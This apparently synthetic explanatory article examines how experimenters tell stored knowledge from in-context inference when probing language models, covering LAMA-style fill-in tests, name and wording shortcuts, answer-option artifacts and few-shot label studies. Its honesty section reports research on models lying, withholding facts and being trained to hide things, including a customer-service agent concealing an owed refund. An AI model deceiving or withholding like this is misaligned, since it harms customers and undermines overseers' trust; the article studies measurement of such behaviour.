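# Separating Stored Knowledge from In-Context Inference in Elicitation Experiments

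## What is the difference between knowing an answer and inferring it from the prompt?

Researchers run elicitation experiments to find out what a language model already knows. They may ask it a question, train it further, or read its internal state. If they ask a question and the model answers correctly, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model learned the fact in training, worked it out from the wording of the question or the text around it, or made an easy guess.

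### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, the weights. Training sets them. The model receives enormous quantities of text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it, and an algorithm nudges the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, the model computes

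$$p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, \dots, w_1)$$

for every token $w_t$ in its vocabulary. To write a whole answer it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Some older models, such as Google's BERT from 2018, trained on a variant of this exercise: they fill in a masked word anywhere in a sentence, using the text on both sides.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed, but the prompt (the text the user supplies) changes from one use to the next. As the model processes a prompt, it computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and the last of these determine the probabilities for the next token.

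The information in an answer can come from the model's weights or from the prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, separate parametric memory, which is stored in the weights, from contextual memory, the activations that form as the model reads its input. "Stored knowledge" here means information that the weights held before the model read the prompt, and "in-context inference" means producing an answer from information in the prompt, whether stated or implied. Every answer uses the weights, since a model can't even read English without them, but an experimenter wants to know whether the weights held a particular fact.

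### Four routes to a birthplace

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, gave the larger version of BERT the sentence "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". Conti, a Baroque composer, was born in Florence. BERT's five most likely completions were, in order, Rome and Florence (about 17% each), Naples (15%), Milan (9%) and Bologna (8%). These percentages assume that the published scores are natural logarithms. If Florence had scored slightly higher than Rome, Petroni and colleagues would have counted the fact as known.

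The model could have recalled Conti's birthplace. In that case, some training text, perhaps an encyclopedia entry, named the city, training stored an association between Conti and the city in the weights, and his name in the prompt was enough for the model to retrieve the city.

With a longer prompt, the model may also take the answer from the prompt. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) tested this deliberately by putting context documents before fill-in-the-blank questions. The added text needn't contain the answer. A paragraph about Conti's boyhood beside the Arno, in sight of Brunelleschi's dome, would let a model infer "Florence" with some stored information about the Arno but none about Conti. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, call this answer leakage, whether the text gives the answer explicitly or implicitly.

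BERT may also be guessing from the name. Someone who had never heard of Conti, but could see that the name was Italian, would probably guess Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna, and BERT's list looks a lot like that. But a faint memory of the right city, mixed with a general sense of where Italians come from, might produce the same list, so we can't tell from one list of probabilities which it was.

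Finally, the model could derive the answer from other facts it has stored. Suppose it learned from one training document that Conti was born in the capital of Tuscany and from another that Florence is that capital, but no document connected the two facts. When asked the bare question, the model might combine them. It would be using nothing from the prompt except the name, and it wouldn't be guessing, but its weights would have held no direct link between Conti and Florence before the question was asked.

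### What "the model knew it" should mean

Derivation is hard to classify because the model uses stored knowledge to infer a fact that is not itself stored. Whether the model knew Conti's birthplace depends on the definition of "know", and researchers use different definitions.

Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, classify knowledge by behaviour alone. They count whatever the supplied text entails as contextual knowledge and everything else in the output as parametric, which may include "memorised facts, spontaneous generalisations, or new inferences". This suits their purpose of measuring how much of a response rests on the documents provided, but it is too coarse for a claim about one fact because it groups recall, guessing and derivation together. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, points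 out the converse problem that apparent reasoning may be recall of existing answers, since models have often trained on the benchmarks used to evaluate them. Small changes to the wording of such benchmarks can sharply lower scores.

Philosophers have argued about the definition of knowledge for much longer, and Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, translate five of their proposals into conditions on a language model. On the strictest of these, a model knows a true statement $p$ only if it meets three conditions:

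- it assigns high confidence to $p$, relative to the alternatives;
- it also believes everything that follows logically from $p$;
- it believes nothing that implies $p$ is false.

This definition is very demanding. Fierro and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. But it also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. Under the strict definition, the model therefore doesn't know that platypuses are mammals, though it does under a looser one that requires only that the model probably gets the relevant consequences right.

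The proposals they draw on also explain why a lucky guess falls short of knowledge. One philosopher holds that a guess isn't a belief, and another that it lacks justification. Fierro and colleagues surveyed about a hundred philosophers and computer scientists, and the definition with the most support across both groups requires a belief to arise from aiming at the truth, which rules out a right answer reached by accident. It was accepted by 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists. This is some support for considering how an answer was reached as well as whether it is right. 54% of the philosophers said that present models don't know anything at all, compared with 31% of the computer scientists.

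An experimenter has to say which claim the experiment tests, even without settling how knowing differs from inferring. The claim may be that the weights store a fact, or only that the model can work the fact out from what the weights store. The weaker claim is enough when the worry is that a model could tell a user something dangerous, because derivation is then as bad as recall. But an experiment on whether a particular document affected the model in training has to show storage, since a model that can derive the fact from other documents will give a misleading answer.

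### Why research on honesty needs the distinction

Whether a model knew an answer or inferred it from the prompt matters little when the question is where a composer was born. It matters much more when a researcher accuses the model of hiding something, because a model can't hide a fact it never had.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, build this distinction into their definitions. A model lies when it makes a statement $S$ that differs from its belief $B$, with the intent that someone accept $S$, and it is merely inaccurate when $B$ is false. To measure $B$, they ask neutrally about the same proposition three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record "no belief", and whatever the model says under pressure doesn't count as a lie. Across 27 models, more training compute went with higher accuracy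 (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty (−0.60), so using accuracy as the measure of honesty would have reversed the trend.

MASK covers only false statements, not withholding, which is the harder case. Researchers can compare a false statement with what the model believes. But a model that replies "I don't know where Conti was born" produces the same words whether it is ignorant or hiding the answer, so researchers can show deception only with separate evidence that it knew the answer.

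That evidence need not concern the weights. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer-service agents whose deployer would rather not pay a refund the customer is owed. Before the conversation begins, the same model gets the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about whether the refund is owed. Its knowledge comes from the prompt. This is not a problem as long as the agent has the same documents when it talks to the customer, because a test of honesty depends on whether the model had the information when it spoke.

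A prompt used to check what a model believes can give a misleading result if it contains information that the original prompt lacked. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) discuss prefills, which are words the experimenter places at the start of the model's reply. They write that a light prefill such as "The answer is" arguably leaves the model's belief unchanged, but one that contains part of the answer may change it. In that case, the experimenter measures a belief that the prefill created. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise the same problem about prompts meant to induce lying. Some of these prompts appear to change what the model believes, so a model that contradicts its earlier statement may be honest both times.

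This problem arises in practice. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively or hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Researchers can avoid questioning a model by inferring what it has stored from its training. One of the conditions *Telling FIBS* (2026) sets for a model to believe a statement is that the model predicts some training corpus well and could not do so without having internalised the statement. Such evidence bears directly on storage, and no prompt can contaminate it. But it is hard to show that the model couldn't have predicted the corpus as well without the fact.

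### Crediting too much and crediting too little

An experimenter can mistakenly credit a model with storing a fact that the prompt supplied, or conclude that it lacks a fact it does store because a bare question failed to elicit it. A model can store a fact without being able to recall it on demand. In honesty research, the first error means calling an ignorant model dishonest, and the second means failing to detect that a model was concealing something.

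Rewording a question, adding solved examples or supplying background may help a model produce what it has stored, but each also gives the model more to infer from. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) shows how hard it is to tell these two effects apart from scores alone. The paper treats a fill-in-the-blank score as only a lower bound on what a model knows, since the question may be poorly worded. It then reports that adding just a few demonstrations to the prompt drastically improved performance. The higher score could mean that the demonstrations drew out facts the bare question had missed, or that they narrowed down the plausible answers.

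### LAMA, the first large test

The fill-in-the-blank test was LAMA (for "language model analysis"), which Petroni and colleagues introduced in the 2019 paper that contains the Conti example. Under their blunt definition, a model knows a fact if it can fill in the missing word of a sentence that expresses it, such as "Dante was born in ___".

Petroni and colleagues took facts from four sources. Google-RE, a set of facts extracted by hand from Wikipedia, provided places and dates of birth and places of death. T-REx, drawn from Wikidata, provided 41 more relations, and ConceptNet provided common-sense relations. The fourth source was SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, 305 of which they rewrote as sentences with a gap. For each relation in Google-RE and T-REx, they wrote one template by hand. Each model then ranked about 21,000 candidate words and scored a point if the right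 one came first. The models got no further training and no accompanying text.

Petroni and colleagues also included a baseline that ignores the subject of the sentence and gives the most common answers for the relation, as counted in the test data. Its score shows how well a model could do by giving the same answers for every subject.

| Relation | Facts | Commonest answer (%) | BERT-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
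| Place of birth | 2,937 | 4.6 | 16.1 |
| Date of birth | 1,825 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Place of death | 765 | 6.8 | 14.0 |
| T-REx, one-to-one relations | 937 | 1.78 | 74.5 |
| T-REx, many-to-many relations | 13,096 | 21.95 | 24.3 |
| T-REx, all relations | 34,039 | 22.03 | 32.3 |

BERT-large did about as well as a conventional system that extracted facts from sentences known to contain them, which was striking at the time. For the present question, it is more interesting to compare BERT-large with a baseline that always gives the same answer. Where each subject has its own answer, as with countries and capitals, the baseline gets almost nothing right and BERT-large gets three-quarters right, which is hard to explain without a good deal of stored information. On many-to-many relations BERT-large barely beats the baseline, and on dates of birth it does slightly worse. Its overall T-REx score of 32.3%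 averages over these very different cases.

Petroni and colleagues argued that their scores were a lower bound on what the models knew, because a better template might have brought out more. It's reasonable to allow for bad templates, which lower the score, but lucky guesses raise it. The score is therefore a lower bound on the number of sentences a model could complete, not on the number of facts it stores.

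*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which introduced the LAMA benchmark, warned that BERT-large might be getting answers right for the wrong reasons, having learned which words tend to occur together. It also found that BERT-large did better when the answer appeared often in the training text, but that how often the subject appeared made no such difference. If the model were mostly recalling facts about particular people and places, we would expect more text about them to help. Guessing would produce a preference for common answers, although facts about common words may also be easier to learn. Later work, reviewed in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), found that BERT could guess some of LAMA's answers from shallow cues in the wording.

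## What can a bare question give away?

A bare question tests stored knowledge without solved examples or background text, which leaves the model little to infer from, but its wording still gives some clues. For example, "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___" shows that the answer is a place where people are born and that the person has an Italian name. A multiple-choice question also lists the right answer among the options, and a yes/no question may name the right answer without any alternatives.

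### The wording of the question

LAMA's scores left open how much of BERT's success came from favouring common answers. Cao and colleagues tested this in 2021 by keeping LAMA's relations and changing how often each answer was right. (They also ran experiments that added solved examples or background text to the prompt, but this one used bare questions.)

WIKI-UNI is a second test set, built from Wikidata with the same 41 relations as LAMA's T-REx portion. For each relation, the facts sharing each answer were counted. Answers with fewer facts than the median count were dropped, and the rest were trimmed to the median. Every birthplace in WIKI-UNI is therefore right equally often, so a model gains almost nothing by favouring big cities.

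BERT-large's mean precision, the share of facts for which its top answer was right, fell from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI. RoBERTa-large, a similar model, fell from 23.65% to 13.59%. BERT's answers had barely changed. Its five most common predictions for a relation made up 58% of its answers on LAMA, on average, and 52% on WIKI-UNI. The five most common true answers on WIKI-UNI cover only 7.78% of the facts, so no five predictions could be right for more than that share. At least 44% of BERT's answers on WIKI-UNI were therefore wrong answers from among its five most common predictions.

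The drop in precision is harder to interpret because Cao and colleagues drew a new set of facts from Wikidata for WIKI-UNI. The subjects therefore differ as well as the answers, and some of the drop may come from more obscure people and places. The precision of 16.47% is still roughly ten times what a model could get by always giving the same answer, so BERT was using something about the subject, whether a stored fact or a clue in the name.

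To see how much the wording contributes by itself, Cao and colleagues masked the subject. They gave BERT "[MASK] was born in [MASK]" and recorded its probabilities for the second gap. Because this prompt names nobody, the probabilities can reflect only the phrase "was born in". In more than half of the relations, the probabilities from subject-masked prompts correlated at above 0.6 with the distribution of BERT's answers to the full WIKI-UNI questions. Cao and colleagues describe BERT's method as "guided guessing", in which the wording supplies a set of likely answers and the subject shifts the odds somewhat.

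It helps that this comparison used WIKI-UNI. On LAMA, some answers are correct more often than others, so even a model with perfect recall would give them often, and its answers could correlate with the subject-free ones. On WIKI-UNI, perfect recall would produce an even spread. But a correlation between two overall distributions can't identify which individual answers were guesses. A model that recalled a fifth of the facts and gave its most common subject-free answers for the rest would produce much the same correlation.

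### Why "better" prompts scored better

Other researchers later found templates that scored higher on LAMA than the ones Petroni and colleagues had written by hand. Cao and colleagues checked whether these templates were better at retrieving facts or only better matched to LAMA's answers. They measured the match with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same answers $y$ is

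$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as $Q$ assigns less probability to answers that are common under $P$. Cao and colleagues computed it between the answers BERT gives when the subject is hidden and the true answers in LAMA.

| Source of the templates | BERT-large precision on LAMA (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
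| Written by hand | 30.36 | 12.27 |
| Mined from text | 39.49 | 10.40 |
| Found by automatic search | 40.36 | 10.27 |

Templates whose subject-free guesses lay closer to LAMA's answers scored higher. Three rows are weak evidence of a trend, but some individual templates provide strong evidence. For the relation "work location", the handwritten template "x used to work in y" scored 11.01% with a divergence of 19.07, while the mined template "x was born in y" scored 40.25% with a divergence of 2.21. The mined template describes the wrong relation, but it scores higher because "was born in" makes BERT name the kind of big city where LAMA's subjects worked.

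A new template can score higher because it removes an obstacle to right answers or because it makes guessing easier. The handwritten template for citizenship, "x is y citizen", scored zero, while "x returned to y" scored 43.58%. The handwritten template probably blocked right answers that BERT could otherwise have given, because the natural word before "citizen" is "French", not "France". Running the new template with the subject hidden shows how much guessing it allows.

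### Names that reveal the answer

The subject's name can give the answer away too. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) asked BERT-base for the native languages of five French-speaking actors. It answered French for Jean Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. The answer for Marais looks like knowledge on its own, but the four wrong answers follow the look of the names. Wrong answers are useful evidence here because, when the name and the fact agree, a right answer can't show whether the model relied on the name.

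Poerner and colleagues then made a harder subset of LAMA, called LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), by removing the questions with the most helpful names. They deleted every question whose answer appears inside the subject's name, such as one asking who makes the Fiat Multipla. This removed 12% of the questions overall and 81% of those about manufacturers. For people, they tested each part of the name separately. With Jean Marais, for example, they asked BERT to complete "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", then repeated the prompt with "Marais". If the right answer was among BERT's top three for either name, they deleted the original question. This removed more than half of the questions about native language and nationality.

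BERT-base fell from 29.2% on LAMA to 20.2% on LAMA-UHN, and BERT-large from 30.6% to 23.0%. LAMA-UHN is unlikely to be just a collection of harder facts, because another version of BERT barely dropped, from 29.1% to 28.2%. In that version, Poerner and colleagues replaced the spelling of the subject's name with a vector, learned from Wikipedia, that stands for that particular person or thing. The vector also adds information of its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the name. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists similar drops for models that researchers had built to hold more facts. K-Adapter, for example, fell from 29.1% to 23.0% on the T-REx questions.

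The model may still know the fact behind a deleted question. BERT, for example, may have learned Jean Marais's native language. The filter removes questions for which a right answer is weak evidence of knowledge, and it discards some answers the model knew along with those it guessed.

Some names are also much better clues than others. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026), which studies language models that guess nationality from names, gives the example of "Lee", which is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries. A single guess rate for all nationality questions would underestimate how often a model can guess correctly from a name like Harumi Inoue and overestimate it for a name like Lee.

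### Telling recall from heuristics and guesswork

Cao and colleagues left testing on left-to-right text predictors, such as current chatbots, to future work. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tested three such models: GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. To get sets of prompts on which a model does just one thing, they sorted prompts by several tests.

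One study counts an answer as confident if it appears among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the question. It counts an answer of the right type as guesswork if it appears for only one paraphrase. For example, GPT-2 XL guessed "Ohio" when completing "Joseph Clay was originally from", but Clay was from Philadelphia.

They then look for shortcuts, or heuristics. They check whether the answer appears in the subject's name and whether the model associates the name with the answer, much as Poerner and colleagues did. They also replace the subject with "He", "She" or "It". If the model's top answer to "Tokyo is the capital city of" is also among its top ten for "It is the capital city of", they mark the answer as possibly due to the wording. This is a version of the hidden-subject test for single questions.

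Finally, they use the subject's Wikipedia page views in 2019 to estimate whether the model could have memorised the fact. An answer counts as exact recall only if it is correct and confident, shows no sign of a shortcut, and concerns a subject with more than 1,000 views.

The heuristics set uses people and places that don't exist, so the model couldn't have stored anything about them. GPT-2 XL gave Japan as the country of citizenship for Hirashima Hideyoshi, Ukraine for Serok Nuvrome and Canada for Balo Windhair. It gave Hell as the origin of Olre Hellspirit. Each answer held for at least five paraphrases, so agreement across paraphrases, which researchers often take as a sign of knowledge, doesn't rule out a guess from the name.

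Saynova and colleagues also examined CounterFact, a set of facts that other researchers had used to study where models store knowledge. GPT-2 XL answers 1,209 of the questions correctly, and the earlier work assumed it had recalled those answers. Saynova and colleagues found signs of a shortcut in 510 of the 1,209. In 355 of those cases the shortcut came from the wording, sometimes together with the subject's name. By their threshold, about 365 of the 1,209 concerned subjects too obscure to have been memorised. Only about 478 passed both checks. Some prompts nearly spell out the answer, such as "plays the sport of ice ___" or "expertise is in the field of quantum ___". Eight contained the word "not" and counted as correct when the model completed a false statement.

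The 510 answers may rest on shortcuts, but they could also reflect stored knowledge. If a model has stored the fact that someone was born in London, its answer will be the same as the one it would give by default for "He". The filters also miss some shortcuts. GPT-2 XL linked the fictional Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy and the fictional Roch Chagnon with anthropology, presumably because of their real namesakes, and no filter caught either. The model gave 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects with no shortcut that the filters could detect.

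The categories seem to correspond to different processing inside the models. Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, which disrupts the model's representation of the subject and then restores individual activations to see which ones bring back the answer. The important activations for exact recall were in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name, while those for guesswork were in late layers, at the end of the prompt. A mixture that was two-thirds guesswork and heuristics still produced the pattern for recall, so an average over correct answers can look like recall even when most of the answers weren't recalled.

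They also trained a small classifier to identify the category from the tracing results, with ordinary non-factual text as a fourth category. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, against 25% by chance. But all the heuristics examples had invented subjects and all the recall examples had well-known ones, so the classifier may partly be detecting whether a name is familiar.

These results extend the older findings about wording and names to left-to-right models, though none of the three is recent. They don't show that BERT's percentages apply to those models, because the percentages depend on how much a given model has stored and what it tends to guess. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) provides some contrary evidence from newer Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Replacing invented names with real ones had no consistent effect on accuracy,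 and changing the names' language of origin in English prompts typically changed it by about one percentage point. But those prompts surround the name with context that largely determines the answer, so the result doesn't show that names have little effect in a bare question.

### Answer options

The problem persists in multiple-choice questions, which have been tested on much more recent models. Researchers delete the question, show the model only the options and measure how often it still picks the right one. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this with four open models on three benchmarks in *Artifacts or Abduction*. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models beat a baseline that always picks the most frequent answer letter, by as much as 33 percentage points.

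They suspected at first that the models had memorised the tests, so they restored the question but listed the correct answer four times, so that only a model that had memorised the correct letter could score well. They also tried blank options and no options. The models beat the baseline in only one case, and only barely, so memorisation probably wasn't the main reason.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, without seeing the questions. Three other models sometimes used a shallow trick in their written reasoning, which suggests how this can happen. Given "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the one that doesn't belong in a kitchen, which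 happened to be the right answer. When the experimenters changed "car engine" to "gas stove", the trick stopped working.

More often, the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false ones or worked out the likely question. When they guessed a question and got the ARC answer right, the guessed question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they got the answer wrong. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success without the question isn't always a flaw, since it can require knowledge and skill. They treat the models' written reasoning as tentative evidence, because it may not accurately describe how the models reached their answers.

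This complicates tests of stored knowledge. A model that reconstructs a question and then answers it may be using the very fact the experimenter is testing for. But the options helped it find that fact, so its score doesn't show that it could have produced the answer without them.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, shows both the problem and the difficulty of fixing it, using 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions" and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". Only the right one uses the Civil Code's wording, so a model that has stored that wording could choose it without knowing that the question is about children.

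Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options, in eight random orders, and discarded the questions it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6, which played no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% on them without seeing the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. Most of the smaller models stayed near chance. The work is a single-author preprint about one exam, but the gap is large, and it means that a question one model can't guess may still be easy for another to guess.

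A score above chance doesn't always mean that a model has read the options, either. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the same questions, but it answered "A" 92% of the time and "A" was right for 29% of them. Ovcharov corrects for this by computing what a model's habit alone would earn:

$$\text{habit score} = \sum_{j \in \{A,B,C,D\}} q_j\, g_j,$$

where $q_j$ is how often the model picks position $j$ and $g_j$ is how often the right answer is there. For Llama 3.1 8B this gives 28.7%, almost its whole score. For GPT-5.6 it gives 25.0%, which leaves 26.5 points that come from the content of the options.

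Ovcharov also ran the test on LEXam, a set of law questions whose options refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii". Models scored at chance because those options mean nothing without the question. An experimenter who needs multiple choice can write options this way, though the statements in the question may still contain clues.

### Questions that contain the answer

"Was Conti born in Florence?" gives the model one candidate answer, so it only has to recognise the city, or find it plausible for someone with an Italian name, rather than recall it. In 2024, Balepur and colleagues came close to testing this by showing models one option at a time, without the question, and asking whether it was true or false. On ARC and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, this worked less well than showing all four options together without the question. But on HellaSwag,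 where models pick the most likely continuation of a short scene, two of the models did better judging each ending alone, so a single candidate can evidently be informative even without a question.

Guessing also pays better. Suppose a model knows a fraction $k$ of the facts and guesses the others correctly at a rate $g$. Its accuracy is then

$$a = k + (1-k)\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{a-g}{1-g}.$$

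If "yes" and "no" are correct equally often and the model guesses blindly when it doesn't know, $g$ is 0.5, and a score of 75% corresponds to knowing half the facts. If the wrong candidates are implausible, $g$ is higher, and the same score corresponds to knowing fewer facts. If every correct answer is "yes", a model that always agrees scores 100% even if it knows none of them.

The experimenter therefore has to choose the false candidates carefully. Asking whether Conti was born in Osaka tests little more than whether the model can tell from his name that he is probably Italian. Asking separately about Rome, Florence and Naples is much better, because all three are plausible for an Italian, and a model that accepts only Florence has picked out the true birthplace from others that also fit his name. One such success could still be luck, so the test needs many people like Conti.

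A question can also give away an answer by presupposing it. "In which Tuscan city was Conti born?" leaves a handful of candidates, with Florence the obvious one. In honesty research, an investigator might ask the customer-service agent from the refund experiment, "Why didn't you tell the customer about the refund you owed them?" This reveals that a refund was due and that the agent didn't mention it, so the agent could confess fluently even if it had never worked out that the refund was due. The investigator can check by asking the agent the same question about a customer who was owed nothing. If it confesses to that as well, its first confession is no evidence that it knew.

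## Do few-shot examples supply the answer or only the format?

Researchers often put a few solved examples before a question because models tend to answer better that way. For Conti's birthplace, the prompt might read "Antonio Vivaldi was born in Venice. Alessandro Scarlatti was born in Palermo. Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___".

Neither example mentions Conti, but a model can still pick up the format from them, which is one word and a full stop, and the type of answer, since "was born in" could also lead to a year or "a poor family". It can also pick up the rule that links question to answer. If half of a longer list of examples ended in "Florence", the model could pick up how common that answer is, which would help if it were guessing. If one of the examples were about Conti, it could copy the answer.

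Few-shot examples can teach a model a rule, but a rule helps only with some relations. No rule leads from a composer's name to a city, so no number of other composers will teach a model where Conti was born. But after "Carbon C, Oxygen O, Nitrogen", a model can answer "N" by copying the first letter, without knowing any chemistry. That rule fails for sodium (Na), so when a relation is fairly regular, the exceptions are a better test of stored knowledge.

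### Ten examples that leave out the answer

Cao and colleagues tested BERT-large on LAMA questions, adding to each question ten random solved examples, none of which shared that question's answer. Mean precision rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. With the examples, 11.81% of the questions went from wrong to right and 5.94% went from right to wrong.

They used Wikidata's categories to work out the type of answer each relation takes, such as a city or a religion, then ranked the right answer among candidates of its own type. Adding the examples raised that rank for 33.05% of questions, left it unchanged for 35.47% and lowered it for 31.47%. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1/rank and equals 1 if the right answer always comes first, went from 0.491 to 0.494. So the examples made BERT more likely to give the right type of answer, but hardly improved its choice among answers of that type.

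The clearest case is citizenship, where ten examples raised the score of the template "x is y citizen" from zero to 43.37%, almost exactly what "x returned to y" scored without examples. Every time the examples corrected an answer, BERT had previously given the wrong type of word.

This is fairly good evidence that the examples removed an obstacle and didn't supply facts. But the extra right answers may not have been stored facts, since the examples would also help BERT give a country it had guessed from the person's name.

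### The dispute over random and flipped labels

In-context learning means that a model gets better at a task from examples in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. In the early 2020s, researchers disagreed about whether models learn anything new this way or only recognise a task they had already learned in training.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models examples with random labels. In a film-review task, for instance, each review in the prompt would be labelled "positive" or "negative" at random. A model that learned the task from these pairs should do very badly, but across 26 datasets and six models, the largest of them GPT-3, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences did more damage, lowering performance by 3 to 16 points for most of the models tested. Replacing the labels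 with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. The models apparently relied on the examples mainly for the kind of text to expect and the possible answers, and much less for which answer went with which text.

Random labels are a fairly weak test, because half of them are right by chance when there are two options. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped every label instead, so that a model that followed the examples would get nearly everything wrong. Small models hardly changed their answers. But the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was clearly following the examples. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while versions of PaLM trained further to follow instructions never dropped below chance. Current chatbots also get that kind of training,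 so the result for plain PaLM may not apply to them.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, called the two processes task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the examples and then relies on what it stored in training. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from the example pairs. They measured recognition with random labels, and learning with arbitrary symbols (such as 0 and 1) as labels in prompts that didn't describe the task. Recognition stayed about the same across model sizes and numbers of examples. Learning improved with both, and with 32 examples the largest models did much better with arbitrary symbols than with random labels. This largely reconciles the two earlier results, since many of the models that ignored random labels were small.

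Pan and colleagues also point out that task learning may partly be a form of task recognition. A model may learn from the prompt that "0" stands for "negative" but still use a stored concept of what a negative review is. The same prompt can therefore test both stored knowledge and in-context inference.

### What newer models do with examples

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, later repeated the random-label test on seven small open models of around a billion parameters. On tasks such as sentiment analysis, scores varied a lot with the share of correctly labelled examples, contrary to what Min and colleagues had found. When only a quarter or none of the examples were labelled correctly, giving the models more examples lowered their scores.

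Wang and colleagues also distinguished recalling facts, such as a country's capital or currency, from interpreting a text in the prompt. In most of the models, the internal components that mattered most for one kind of task overlapped little with those that mattered most for the other. The dispute has mostly been about classifying texts, so its results may not apply to recalling facts.

Flipped labels also seem to disrupt small models without fully teaching them the new rule. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified 90.4% of one set of film reviews correctly with no examples, 92.5% with eight correct examples and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. The paper concludes that such models can't learn reversed labels, based mainly on an "override rate" of exactly zero. But that rate counts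 answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures are more useful, and they show that the flipped examples left the model close to chance.

Wang and colleagues report that their models did learn flipped labels, but they measured learning as improvement over a prompt with no examples. Llama 3.1 8B also improves by that measure. It agrees with the flipped labels about 10% of the time without examples and 53% of the time with eight, but 53% is still barely better than guessing.

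Examples can also make a model fail a question it would otherwise get right. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, had six models without chat training, of up to 8 billion parameters, decide whether short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", fitted a dog or a cat. Most of them do this easily without examples. After eight examples that all had the label "cat", no model got more than 12% of the dogs right. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, four of the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu could read the right answer from the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B nearly every time, before later layers overrode it. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the model couldn't tell a dog from a cat. Normal chat formatting made the effect much weaker in one chat model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, but it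 helped some model families more than others.

There is some evidence that different parts of a model handle task recognition and task learning. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, identified different attention heads (components that move information between positions in the prompt) for each. The recognition heads shift the model's internal state towards the set of possible labels, and the learning heads turn it towards the right label within that set. This resembles what Cao and colleagues saw in BERT, where examples helped with the type of answer but not with the choice among answers of that type.

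Strong recent models may need examples less, at least on familiar tasks. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked solutions no longer improved these models' mathematical reasoning and mainly put the output in the expected format. But on an unfamiliar task, examples can do more than set the format. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) assigned fruits to the points of a grid and gave models a long list of the fruits passed on a random walk between neighbouring points. The models then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Each solved puzzle in the prompt used a new assignment of fruits, so the models could neither recall the answer nor copy it. The solved puzzles still improved accuracy in nine models from seven families.

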